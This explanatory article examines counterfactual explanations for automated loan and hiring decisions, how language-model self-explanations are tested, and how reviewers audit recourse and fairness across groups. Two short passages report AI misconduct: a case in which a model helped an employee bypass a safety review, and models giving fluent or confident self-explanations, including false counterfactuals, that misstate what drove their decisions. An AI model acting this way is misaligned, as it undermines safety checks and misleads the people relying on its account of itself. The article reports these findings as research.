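The bank's formula gives the same score every time, so one rerun shows whether a counterfactual is valid. Language models usually generate each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the output is, so the same application can be approved in one run and refused in the next.

Suppose a language model approves both the original application and the altered one in half of all runs. The change makes no difference, but a tester who runs each version once will see the original refused and the altered one approved a quarter of the time.

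When a language model's decisions vary between runs, the effect of a change can be measured by running both versions many times and comparing the approval rates. If the model approves the original in 3 of 30 runs and the altered version in 24 of 30, the change raised the approval rate from 10% to 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the second figure. The explanation should give the rate, since "the model would have approved you" would be false one time in five.

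Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured behaviour this way in a system called CHIVE. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B made a mistake in 26 of 30 runs when describing what a short piece of code did. After they renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. When testing whether anyone could predict such effects, they counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

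Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but a small change in the wording of the question can still alter a borderline decision. The bank could instead decide by a majority of five runs. If the runs were independent, the altered application's chance of approval would rise from 80% to 94%, and the original's would fall from 10% to about 1%. The bank could then come much closer to guaranteeing approval to an applicant who made the changes described in a valid explanation.

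### Whether a fluent reason is evidence

The fluent reason a model gives for a decision may have had no influence on it, and the failed reruns support the Dutch data protection authority's rejection of such self-explanations. But other experiments have found that models' explanations do contain real information.

Those experiments measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations helped for every model tested. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped both human participants and language models acting as judges, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. The explanations also made people more confident.

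Explanations can be helpful on average but wrong for a particular applicant. Someone who reads a hundred of them may learn that work experience affects the model's decisions, but a refused applicant sees only one and may give up a job because of it. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker models predict what would happen, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific counterfactuals that were often false.

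Researchers also disagree about whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that it does. But Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same records of how one of them behaved, and the other model predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did. They got the same result when they reversed the roles. A bank can check an explanation without settling this question, because it can run the altered application through the model.

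### Testing decisions from outside

A tester can also ignore the model's own account and choose the edits herself. For the job application, she might replace "two years" with "four years", change nothing else, and compare the acceptance rates over 30 runs of each version. Tamkin and colleagues built DiscrimEval, the set of hypothetical decisions that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used, to test for discrimination in this way. It repeats 70 scenarios, varying the person's gender, race and age. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues described everyone as a 20-year-old white woman, so their results don't show whether the models discriminated.

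Each edit must change only one fact. Changing the name Emily to Mohammed alters the applicant's apparent sex as well as her apparent ethnicity, so a change in the acceptance rate wouldn't show which one mattered. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits with this fault before using the results as test questions.

Some causes of a decision lie outside the application. In one CHIVE case, a model helped an employee bypass a safety review, and the investigation traced this to the operator's instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". An employer's hidden instructions could affect a hiring decision in the same way. A tester who can edit only the application would never discover this, so the employer has to test its instructions too.

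CHIVE automates this work. A language model finds an unexpected response, proposes causes, and runs 5 to 15 experiments to test them, for about one or two dollars per case. Karvonen and colleagues used general conversations, not loan or job applications, but the procedure doesn't depend on the subject.

Three tools that read a model's internal activity were also tried as replacements for the experiments, but none improved predictions of which edits would change the model's behaviour. The tools often detected both the relevant words and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

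### Models that only write the explanation

A bank can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping its formula or rules for the decision and using a language model only to put the explanation into words. A search program then finds the counterfactual, so the language model doesn't have to explain its own decision, though the explanation it writes can still be wrong.

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 language models on refusals by seven rule systems, including American rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The language model correctly gave the assets as a reason but did not mention the home, which would still disqualify the family if it reduced its assets and applied again.

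Several separate sets of facts may each be enough for a refusal, leaving aside whatever the person is applying for. If the person may change only certain facts mentioned in the explanation, doing so can reverse the decision only if those facts include at least one from every set. Here one set contains the assets and another contains the home, so an explanation that mentions only the assets does not give the person a way to reverse the refusal.

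Explanations from the five most advanced models passed this test in 92% to 99% of refusals with several possible reasons. Those from open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed in 23% to 70%. When a refusal had four or more separate reasons, even the most advanced models averaged 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

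Checking whether an explanation's stated reasons are true doesn't show whether acting on it would lead to approval. Three language model judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, but these ratings hardly distinguished explanations that could work from those that couldn't. When Arunkumar V asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would lead to approval, the best judge ranked a working explanation above a failing one 97% of the time, and the weakest did so 67% of the time.

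The test also passes explanations that mention the right facts but recommend the wrong changes to them. Arunkumar V therefore extracted the recommended changes from three small models' explanations and ran the rules on them exactly as written. The advice succeeded in only 17% to 21% of cases when the models had to work it out themselves, and in 30% to 69% when the prompt included the smallest change that would work.

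So the models sometimes lost or altered a correct answer while putting it into words. Before sending a letter, the bank's program should extract the recommended changes from the finished text and run them through the decision model. If the loan applicant's letter gives an income of £46,000 when the search program found £56,000, this check will catch the mistake. Inserting the number into a fixed sentence would avoid it.

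## Presenting the explanation to the person affected

A letter can give the refused applicant a correct figure and still mislead her about what it means. Suppose the invented bank writes:

> Unfortunately, you do not qualify for a loan at this time. To qualify, you need to increase your income to £56,000.

A better notice might read:

> On 5 October 2026, our computer system refused your loan application. No member of staff took part in the decision. Our records show that you earn £30,000 a year, have been in your job for 2 years, owe £12,000 and missed 1 payment in the past year. This gave you a score of −1.3, and we approve applications that score 0 or more. The enclosed sheet shows how each fact affected your score. We would have approved your application if our records had shown any of the following, with everything else the same: (1) an income of £56,000; (2) an income of £40,000 and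 a debt of £4,000; or (3) a debt of £7,000 and no missed payments. If our records are wrong, you can send us a payslip, bank statement or other proof, and we will correct them and run your application again. If you disagree with the decision for any other reason, you have until 5 January 2027 to ask a member of staff to review it and tell them why. If you apply again between 5 October 2027 and 5 April 2028, we will approve the loan as long as you earn at least £30,000, work for the same employer, owe no more than £8,000 and have missed no further payments.

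The first notice is wrong to say that she needs to earn £56,000, because £40,000 would have been enough if her debt had been £4,000. The second describes the refused application in the past tense and makes a separate promise about a future one. The third item in the list is there only for her to check, because she can't undo a missed payment.

The words "with everything else the same" mean that £56,000 from a new employer wouldn't have been enough. For the same reason, the promise applies only if she stays with her employer.

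The dates matter because the bank may retrain its model. If the bank won't make a promise, it should at least say that the figures describe the model it used on 5 October and may not apply later. It can safely write "at least £30,000" because a higher income never lowers the score in this model. With a neural network, it would have to check the whole range first.

The better notice also separates correcting the record from contesting the decision. An applicant whose record is accurate may still object to how the bank used it, as the Finnish borrower could. The first notice doesn't explain how to do either, and because it doesn't show her the record, she wouldn't find out that her debt was recorded incorrectly.

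### Whether counterfactuals are easy to understand

Supporters of counterfactual explanations often say that people find them easy to understand because everyone thinks about what might have been. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users, though the review also gives the number as 25. Only 7 had been compared with a rival method in a user study. Many of the studies had few participants or weak statistics, and many compared giving a counterfactual with giving no explanation. Such a comparison can show that an explanation helps, but not that a counterfactual is the best one to give.

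Very small studies still appear. The one in *iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for altering texts, had three participants and 10 news examples.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four larger experiments. In the first, 177 people saw 16 decisions by an app. For some people, the app decided whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, and for others, whether chemicals were safe to handle. Half the explanations were counterfactual (for example, a driver would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach), and half were causal (he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach). People rated how helpful each explanation was, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

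Participants in Celar and Byrne's experiment rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but both kinds led to equally accurate predictions of the system's decisions. According to Celar and Byrne, an earlier experiment by Warren and colleagues, with 127 people, also found no difference in accuracy, although counterfactuals led to higher satisfaction and trust. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, writes that counterfactuals improved accuracy in the earlier experiment too, which could be true compared with no explanation. Byrne worked on both experiments, so her account is probably more reliable.

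In the second experiment, people made their own decisions about the cases instead of predicting the app's, and this time counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. Celar and Byrne theorize that a counterfactual makes people think of two situations, what happened and what would have happened otherwise, while a causal explanation at first brings only one to mind. Thinking of the second situation gives people more information but takes more mental effort.

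These experiments changed the wording but not the content. A counterfactual loan notice would also add information, since "we refused you because your income was £30,000" doesn't include the £56,000 figure. It might therefore help applicants more than these results suggest.

In the last two experiments, the app's decisions and explanations were wrong. People found these explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to notice the mistakes. Celar and Byrne mention finance as another area where people may have few beliefs. Someone refused a loan may find a bad explanation as hard to notice as someone reading about an unfamiliar chemical would.

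Experiments comparing counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. Keane and colleagues report that counterfactuals had the most impact of the four kinds Dodge and colleagues tested, one of which cited similar cases. But they list a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues among those in which counterfactuals took more effort or did no better than the alternatives. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wang and Yin that is almost the reverse of Warren and colleagues' result: counterfactuals helped people predict a system's decisions but didn't reliably raise their trust in it.

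To learn whether people understand its notice, a bank therefore has to test them rather than ask whether they like it. It could ask whether an income of £56,000 in a new job would have been enough. Anyone who says yes has missed the words "with everything else the same" in the notice.

### What satisfied people in CounterEval

People's ratings still show what they want from an explanation. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected a set of ratings called CounterEval in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They took counterfactuals that programs had produced from data on income and diabetes, and altered some to make them better or worse. In one, a divorced 31-year-old woman who worked 20 hours a week would earn an above-average salary if she got a bachelor's degree. In another, the suggested change was to a person's place of birth.

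In an online survey, Domnich and colleagues had 206 people rate 30 of these explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, then discarded 10 people's answers as unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 4.82 for understanding the wording but 3.02 for satisfaction, which shows that people can understand an explanation and still find it unsatisfying. The averages don't show how a typical program would do, because the researchers deliberately worded every explanation clearly and included bad advice.

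In the 2025 analysis of these ratings, Domnich and colleagues estimated how much satisfaction rose with each extra point for one quality when the other ratings stayed the same:

| Quality | What people judged | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The changes would bring about the wanted outcome | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | The changes are realistic | +0.36 |
| Completeness | The explanation is sufficient | +0.17 |
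| Complexity | The explanation is too simple (−2) to too complex (2) | +0.08 |
| Consistency | Its parts don't contradict each other | +0.07 |
| Fairness | It is unbiased and avoids sensitive facts | +0.02 |
| Understandability | The wording is clear | −0.07 |

Together, the seven qualities accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the other five accounted for 58%. The figure for fairness is too small to distinguish from zero. The ratings tended to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their effects, so the negative figure for understandability doesn't mean that clear wording lowers satisfaction.

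Trust and feasibility come first partly because the survey defined a satisfying explanation as one that "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", which is close to saying that the advice is realistic and would work. The Finnish borrower's explanation would score badly by that definition, although it was exactly what he needed for a complaint. A bank that sent only the explanations people found most satisfying would tend to leave out unlawful reasons.

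Domnich and colleagues also report that people with medical or machine-learning experience rated explanations differently from others. This is weak evidence, because they tested six characteristics and neither result would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

Keane and colleagues describe an earlier finding that fits the value people placed on completeness. Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm varied the number of changes in an explanation, and people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. Search programs usually aim for as few changes as possible, but this finding is a reason to include the option of a £40,000 income with a £4,000 debt for the loan applicant, even though the option of a £56,000 income is simpler.

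### Predicting the ratings without asking people

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers would like to predict people's judgments automatically. The obvious predictors to try are the measures that benchmarks already report, such as the number of changed variables. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such measures with ratings by 167 people. Each person rated 12 explanations from a pool of 85, which concerned whether mushrooms were edible, how overweight people were and whether patients had heart disease.

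Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the combined rating, at 0.31. This score compares an altered record's distance from cases with the wanted outcome to its distance from other cases. No other measure's correlation reached 0.1. In the mushroom data, several measures had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with some ratings. In the obesity data, most correlations were positive, and in the heart disease data, none was significant.

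Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, however, because participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the scale wasn't reversed, the results show the opposite preferences. The conclusion that the measures are unreliable guides to people's opinions holds either way.

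Combining measures didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several prediction methods, and on average even the best method did worse than predicting the average rating every time. With only 25 to 30 explanations for each topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. It therefore doesn't rule out a moderate one, though a developer would need a strong one to replace user studies with these measures.

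Language models did better on CounterEval. Domnich and colleagues sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high, so a random guess has a one in three chance of being right. Without training on the ratings, the best models were right about 60% of the time. After training, Llama 3 70B was right 85% of the time when it had seen other ratings of the same explanations, and 81% on explanations that were new to it, which is the figure that matters more to a developer with a new method.

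The results for the new explanations varied widely between qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 92% | 100% |
| Fairness | 67% | 100% |
| Satisfaction | 50% | 88% |
| Consistency | 83% | 88% |
| Complexity | 42% | 83% |
| Completeness | 33% | 75% |
| Feasibility | 54% | 67% |
| Trust | 50% | 50% |

The model was weakest on trust and feasibility, the two qualities most closely linked to satisfaction. With only six new explanations, a different result for one would change a figure by 17 percentage points. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

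Average ratings can also hide disagreement between people. When Domnich and colleagues trained the model to imitate four individual participants, it matched three of them about 90% of the time or slightly less, and the fourth only 66%. A program like this could help a bank discard bad draft explanations, but the bank would still have to test the rest on people.

### Building people's expectations into the search

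Another approach is to make the search program favour changes that people should find sensible. Domnich's method, CoDiCE, does this by adding two ideas to the usual search for a close counterfactual.

One is diffusion distance. Imagine a walker who starts at one person's record and keeps jumping at random to similar records. Two records x and y are close if, wherever walkers start, they are about equally likely to be at x or y after t jumps:

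D(x, y, t)² = Σ (p_t(x|z) − p_t(y|z))² / φ₀(z), added up over all starting records z

Here p_t(x|z) is the chance of getting from z to x in t jumps, and φ₀(z) is the share of a very long walk spent at z. FACE, which also searches past records, looks for one short route. Diffusion distance counts many routes at once, so it favours destinations with plenty of similar people along the way.

The other idea is directional coherence, which requires each change to move in the direction that makes the desired decision more likely. An income of £62,000 with a debt of £15,000 would have got the loan applicant approved, but she would find it absurd to be told to borrow another £3,000. CoDiCE would penalise that answer because extra debt lowers her chances.

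Domnich compared CoDiCE with four older methods, including DiCE and FACE, on six datasets, and reports that its counterfactuals were more feasible and coherent. The comparison used computational measures, and Liedeker and colleagues' results suggest that people might not agree with them. Liedeker and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. The setting was abstract, so the result may not apply to loans, but it suggests that plausible counterfactuals aren't always the best for teaching. Directional coherence seems the safer of the two ideas for a notice, because people will spot contradictory advice at once.

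### When an explanation persuades too well

An explanation can also lead someone to accept a decision she ought to challenge. UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a study with Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The press release doesn't describe either explanation as counterfactual, so the study is about explanations in general.

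On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 after an explanation of the outcome. The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to people feeling that the court respected them.

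The drop in appeals is a benefit if it comes from people who had no grounds to appeal, since they save time and money, but a harm if it comes from people whose cases the court got wrong. The press release includes no comparison between right and wrong decisions, so we can't tell from its figures which happened.

A bank that judges an explanation only by whether appeals fall cannot tell whether it discourages everyone equally or helps people recognise mistakes. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal without an explanation. The bank would receive 50 appeals, 10 of them from people it wrongly refused. If an explanation discourages everyone equally and appeals fall to 40, only 8 will come from people wrongly refused. If it helps people recognise mistakes, 16 of the 40 appeals might come from that group.

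Keane and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that left out sensitive facts, such as race and gender, misled people into trusting a model more. Domnich and colleagues cite a finding by Zemla and colleagues that people preferred explanations of everyday events that gave several causes, even when some of the added causes were false. A bank could therefore make a notice more convincing by leaving out an embarrassing reason or adding a respectable one.

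People's sense of fairness depends on more than the explanation. Pfeuffer reports an online experiment with 929 people in which the strongest single predictor of how fair an AI system seemed was whether its decision went in the person's favour. A bank should therefore test its refusal notice on people who have been refused, or who at least imagine that they have been. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people thought AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI gave them a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret. A hearing has an advantage over an explanation alone because it lets people point out mistakes as well as making them feel respected.

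The bank could test whether a notice is too persuasive by planting errors in some volunteers' records, sending volunteers different versions of the notice and counting how many ask for a correction. The best version would lead more volunteers with planted errors to ask, without prompting many requests from those whose records were correct. If the bank measured only satisfaction, it could end up choosing a notice that stopped both groups from asking.

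### Letting applicants set their own limits

A printed notice has to guess which changes an applicant can make. An interactive tool can ask her. She might enter the highest income she could realistically earn, the lowest debt she could reach and how long she could wait, and the program would search within those limits:

| Her limits | One answer |
|---|---|
| Income up to £36,000, no waiting | An income of £36,000 and a debt of £2,000 |
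| Income up to £36,000, debt no lower than £5,000, no waiting | None |
| The same, but she can wait a year | An income of £30,000 and a debt of £8,000, if she stays in her job and misses no more payments |

When the program finds nothing, the tool should show her which limit prevented a result. In the second row, for example, it could show that an income of £42,000 would be enough with a debt of £5,000. Otherwise she might conclude that the bank will never lend to her. Budde and colleagues' simulations suggest that the program will often find nothing if people rule out several variables.

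Some evidence suggests that seeing several options helps. Domnich describes a laboratory study by Bove and colleagues in which 112 people used an interface that showed more than one counterfactual, which improved their understanding and satisfaction. The study doesn't show whether people set sensible limits or whether the resulting advice works for them.

A search that obeys the applicant's limits can hide unlawful reasons for a refusal, as can any search restricted to changes a person can make. So before the tool asks for her limits, it should show her the recorded facts and any counterfactuals that involve facts she cannot change. It should also keep the buttons for correcting the facts and contesting the decision on every screen. The bank should keep her limits out of her credit record, so that she can say she has no prospect of a pay rise without worrying that it will count against her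 next time.

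## Reviewing a whole decision system

An explanation given to one loan applicant shows how the bank's model treats that person's record. It doesn't show how many rejected applicants have no way of changing the result, or whether women have to change more than men to get a loan. To find out, a reviewer has to produce explanations for many people by the same method and compare them.

### Drawing the sample

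A reviewer, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, should draw cases from the complete log of decisions, including approvals, rather than from the bank's own letters. The bank may have written only to people who asked, and it may have changed its search program or its limits on income and debt during the year. The reviewer should also draw a fixed number of cases from each group, because a random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 people from a group that makes up 5% of applicants.

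Before looking at any results, the reviewer should decide which version of the model to test, which variables may change and how far, and which distance measure and search program to use. She then runs the model on each original record. If the result differs from the logged decision, either the bank has given her a different model or an employee overrode the original one, and she needs to find out which. After the search, she runs every counterfactual through the model again and records who got no usable answer.

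Small samples can mislead a reviewer. Suppose 22% of 200 refused men and 30% of 200 refused women have no usable counterfactual. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so it could be due to chance. With 800 of each, the margin would fall to about 4.

### Whether any recourse exists

Some people receive a fixed prediction, a refusal that nothing they can do would change. Suppose the loan applicant's income can rise by at most £5,000, her debt can't fall below £6,000, and she needs the loan now, so her years in the job and her missed payment stay as they are. The most she can gain is 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85, but she needs 1.3 to be approved.

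That sum settles the matter for a linear model. For other models, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, list every record the person could reach and run the model on each. They call the list a reachable set:

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

Here x is the person's record and A(x) is the set of changes open to them. In steps of £1,000, the loan applicant could have 6 incomes (£30,000 to £35,000) and 7 debts (£6,000 to £12,000), which makes 42 possible records. If a model rejects all 42, she has no recourse, however complicated the model is.

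To list every permitted change, a solver finds one, excludes it and searches again until none is left. The list can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the program lists changes to unrelated variables separately and combines them afterwards. The list doesn't depend on the model, so a reviewer can reuse it for every model the bank is considering. An incomplete list can prove that recourse exists but not that it doesn't. If the program runs out of time after 30 records and the model rejects them all, recourse may still exist.

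The result also depends on how long the person can wait. After another year in the same job with no more missed payments, the applicant would score 0.45 and get the loan with an income of £35,000 and a debt of £6,000. A reviewer who reports that someone has no recourse should therefore state the period that finding covers.

Kothari and colleagues looked for fixed predictions in three public credit datasets. These are the shares of refused people who had no recourse under three kinds of model (XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees):

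| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The audit used only limits that apply to everyone. Real applicants face further limits, so the true shares are probably higher. This kind of audit can show that a model shuts people out, but it can't certify that a model gives everyone a realistic chance.

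The share of people without recourse varies a lot between models, so a bank can easily reduce it by choosing a different model. On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest ranked applicants about equally well, but XGBoost left far fewer people without recourse. The random forest's 0.2% on Give Me Some Credit isn't necessarily good news, because the test counts any reachable approval, even one that requires a lower income. Cheon and colleagues found such a case when they calculated responsiveness scores.

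A model can produce fixed predictions without anyone intending it. In a small invented example, Kothari and colleagues use two facts about loan applicants: whether they have applied before and whether they are 60 or over. The most accurate possible model refuses everyone for whom both are true. Neither fact can later become false, so none of these 42 people can change their prediction, including 15 who would have repaid. A lender might never notice, because it sees repayments only from people it approves.

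Fixed predictions aren't always a fault. A system that detects harmful posts should be hard for the people who write them to get round.

### When a search finds nothing

Most search programs can miss recourse that exists, so finding none doesn't show that a person has none. Kothari and colleagues ran DiCE on the people whom the XGBoost model refused in the HELOC data. DiCE found no recourse for 42.7% of them. About half of these people had none, but the rest, 21.1% of everyone refused, had an option that DiCE missed.

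DiCE found no change for 42.7% of refused people and suggested impossible changes to another 42.1%. It gave only about 15% a change they could make, although 77.7% had one. A reviewer who took DiCE's failure to find a change as proof that none existed would report that 42.7% had no recourse, when the true figure was 22.3%. If she also trusted its suggestions without checking them, she would report changes that many people couldn't make.

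The integer programme of Ustun, Spangher and Liu can prove that a linear model offers no recourse, but only under the limits on changes that the programme can represent. It treats each variable separately, so it can't require that someone whose account gets two years older also ages by two years. With only these simple limits, about 99% of the people refused by the HELOC logistic regression appeared to have recourse, but 22.2% had none once the links between variables were included.

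Reachable sets only work on variables with a countable number of values, so Kothari and colleagues divide incomes and similar amounts into ranges. They also assume that the effect of each action is certain. A pay rise that may or may not reduce someone's debt would need a different test, one that gives a probability.

### Comparing what different groups must do

Once the reviewer knows who has recourse, she can compare how much it requires of each group. The usual measure, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the average size of the smallest working change among the people refused in a group:

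average cost for group g = (1/n) × Σ cost(x), over the n refused people in g

Suppose the invented bank has 12 applicants, 6 from each of two groups, and approves 3 from each. If the refused applicants can change only their incomes, these are the results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Scores of refused applicants | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 | −0.8, −1.2, −1.6 |
| Extra income needed | £4,000, £8,000, £12,000 | £16,000, £24,000, £32,000 |
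| Average | £8,000 | £24,000 |

A reviewer who compared only approval rates would miss that refused applicants in group B need a rise three times as large. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) shows that equal approval rates can hide such a gap even when a model makes no mistakes. In its example, two groups have the same average income, which is also the threshold for approval, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out. The model approves half of each group, but refused people in the more varied group need a rise twice as large on average.

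Leaving out people who cannot change their predictions distorts the comparison. Suppose the person in group B who needs £32,000 more could never earn it. If the reviewer dropped that case, the group's average would fall to £20,000, and the group would look better off because one member had no recourse. The reviewer should therefore report the share of people without recourse beside the average.

The average also ignores how many people the bank refuses. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proposes multiplying each group's average by its refusal rate. If refused people in both groups need £10,000 more on average, but the bank refuses 20% of one group and 60% of the other, the figures per applicant are £2,000 and £6,000.

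They also define a social burden, which covers only people who deserved approval:

social burden = average cost for qualified people refused × share of qualified people refused

This is a better measure of injustice, because these people have to change to make up for the model's error. But it is much harder to calculate for a lender's decisions. Barrainkua and colleagues tested it on the Adult income data, which record everyone's true outcome. A bank doesn't know which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a reviewer would have to estimate that, perhaps from loans those applicants got elsewhere.

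A bank could narrow the gap between groups just by making things worse for the better-off group, so Barrainkua and colleagues also report the burden on the worst-off group. Their training method, MISOB, gives extra weight to qualified people whom the model refuses and who would need large changes to be accepted. In one test comparing racial groups, it widened the gap in burdens from 0.03 to 0.85 but cut the worst-off group's burden from 4.56 to 3.01. Every group's burden fell, and accuracy rose slightly.

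Some of that gain may have little to do with recourse. The original model approved only 6% of the group it approved least often, and MISOB raised this to 15%. Lowering the approval threshold might have achieved part of that increase.

### Causal measures and later proposals

All these measures of effort treat each variable as if it could change alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues replace the smallest change to a record with the action that takes the least effort in a structural causal model, which accounts for how changing one variable affects others. If a pay rise also leads people in one group, but not another, to pay off debt, people in the first group need less effort to make up the same shortfall.

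They add a stricter test for individuals, under which recourse is fair to a person if it would have taken her the same effort had she belonged to a different group. A system can fail this test even when the group averages are equal, because some members of each group may gain as much as others lose.

A model can fail this test even if group membership never changes its decisions. Suppose a person's income relative to the threshold is u in one group and 2u in the other, where u represents her background circumstances. If u is −1, she is refused in both groups, but she needs a rise of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes the same distinction between fair decisions and fair recourse. It also describes research on credit and reoffending in which some groups had to change more variables, and by larger amounts.

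Under some assumptions, a model passes the individual test if it uses only variables that group membership doesn't affect. This restriction can make the model much less accurate, since sex or age may affect nearly everything a lender records. In one simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, it cut a logistic regression's accuracy from 86.6% to 65.3%. They also suggest that the remedy may be something outside the model, such as subsidies for a group that faces higher costs.

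In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) define an action's effectiveness as the share of a group for whom it works. Equal effectiveness requires similar success rates in both groups. Equal choice requires both groups to have the same number of actions that work for at least a set share of their members, such as 60%.

Suppose the refused applicants in groups A and B all owe at least £12,000, and the bank offers them two actions. Earning £12,000 more adds 0.6 to a score, which is enough to get everyone in group A approved but nobody in group B. Paying off £12,000 adds 1.2, which is enough for everyone in group A and two of the three in group B. So group A has two effective actions and group B has one.

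Ezzeddine and colleagues train a program to produce explanations that meet these conditions. The program may help applicants, but it would be a bad tool for a review because it looks for options that make the groups appear equal. The researchers recognise this danger and require the model itself to be fair first. A reviewer should use a search that ignores group membership, so that any disparity in the model can show up.

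Robust advice, which is designed to still work after the model changes, may widen the gap. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi tested three robust methods on 39 datasets in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026). They report that robust advice pushes people towards records where good outcomes are common. Those records tend to reflect how the majority behaves, so the advice adds to the burden on underrepresented groups. They propose that the lender choose, from several equally good new models, one under which more of the old advice still works. This moves some of the burden to the lender, as a promise to honour its advice would. This gives reviewers a reason to measure the changes the lender actually recommends, including any safety margin, as well as the smallest changes that would work.

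### Summaries for whole groups

A reviewer with 2,000 counterfactuals needs a way to see patterns in them. AReS, which Kaivalya Rawal and Himabindu Lakkaraju published in 2020, produces a short set of nested rules. One rule might be, "For applicants under 30 who rent, if debt is over £10,000, reduce it to £4,000." The program searches for rules that cover many people, usually change the decision, require small changes and are easy to read.

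GLOBE-CE, from 2023, instead finds one direction of change for a whole group and works out how far each member would have to go. If the direction is a higher income, the invented bank's two groups look like this:

| Rise in income | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| £8,000 | 67% | 0% |
| £12,000 | 100% | 0% |
| £16,000 | 100% | 33% |
| £24,000 | 100% | 67% |
| £32,000 | 100% | 100% |

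(The percentages are shares of the people whom the bank first refused.)

This tells the reviewer more than the averages of £8,000 and £24,000, because it shows that everyone in group A needs a smaller rise than anyone in group B. But a single direction of change can represent a varied group unfairly. If half its members could most easily pay off debt and the other half could most easily earn more, any one direction will overstate the difficulty for some of them because of the summary, not the model.

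Some programs also search for the subgroups with the worst results. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe one called FACTS, which looks for combinations of characteristics that occur often in the data and compares recourse between protected groups within each combination. The more combinations a program tries, the more will look bad by chance, so a reviewer should treat any subgroup it finds as a lead and test it on a new sample of decisions.

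### Evidence of discrimination

A counterfactual can prove that a decision depended on a protected attribute. If the search changes an applicant's race and exam score together, as it did for both black students in the law-school experiment, the reviewer can restore the original race, keep the new score and run the model again. If the model returns to its original decision, race made the difference for that record.

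The absence of such a counterfactual proves very little, even if the search was free to alter race. A model can put one group at a disadvantage without receiving race as an input. Suppose the invented bank took 0.5 off the score of anyone living in a certain district, where 80% of one group's applicants live and 10% of the other's. On average, the first group would lose 0.35 points more than the second, but no counterfactual could mention race. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite a proof that counterfactuals can hide a model's unfairness.

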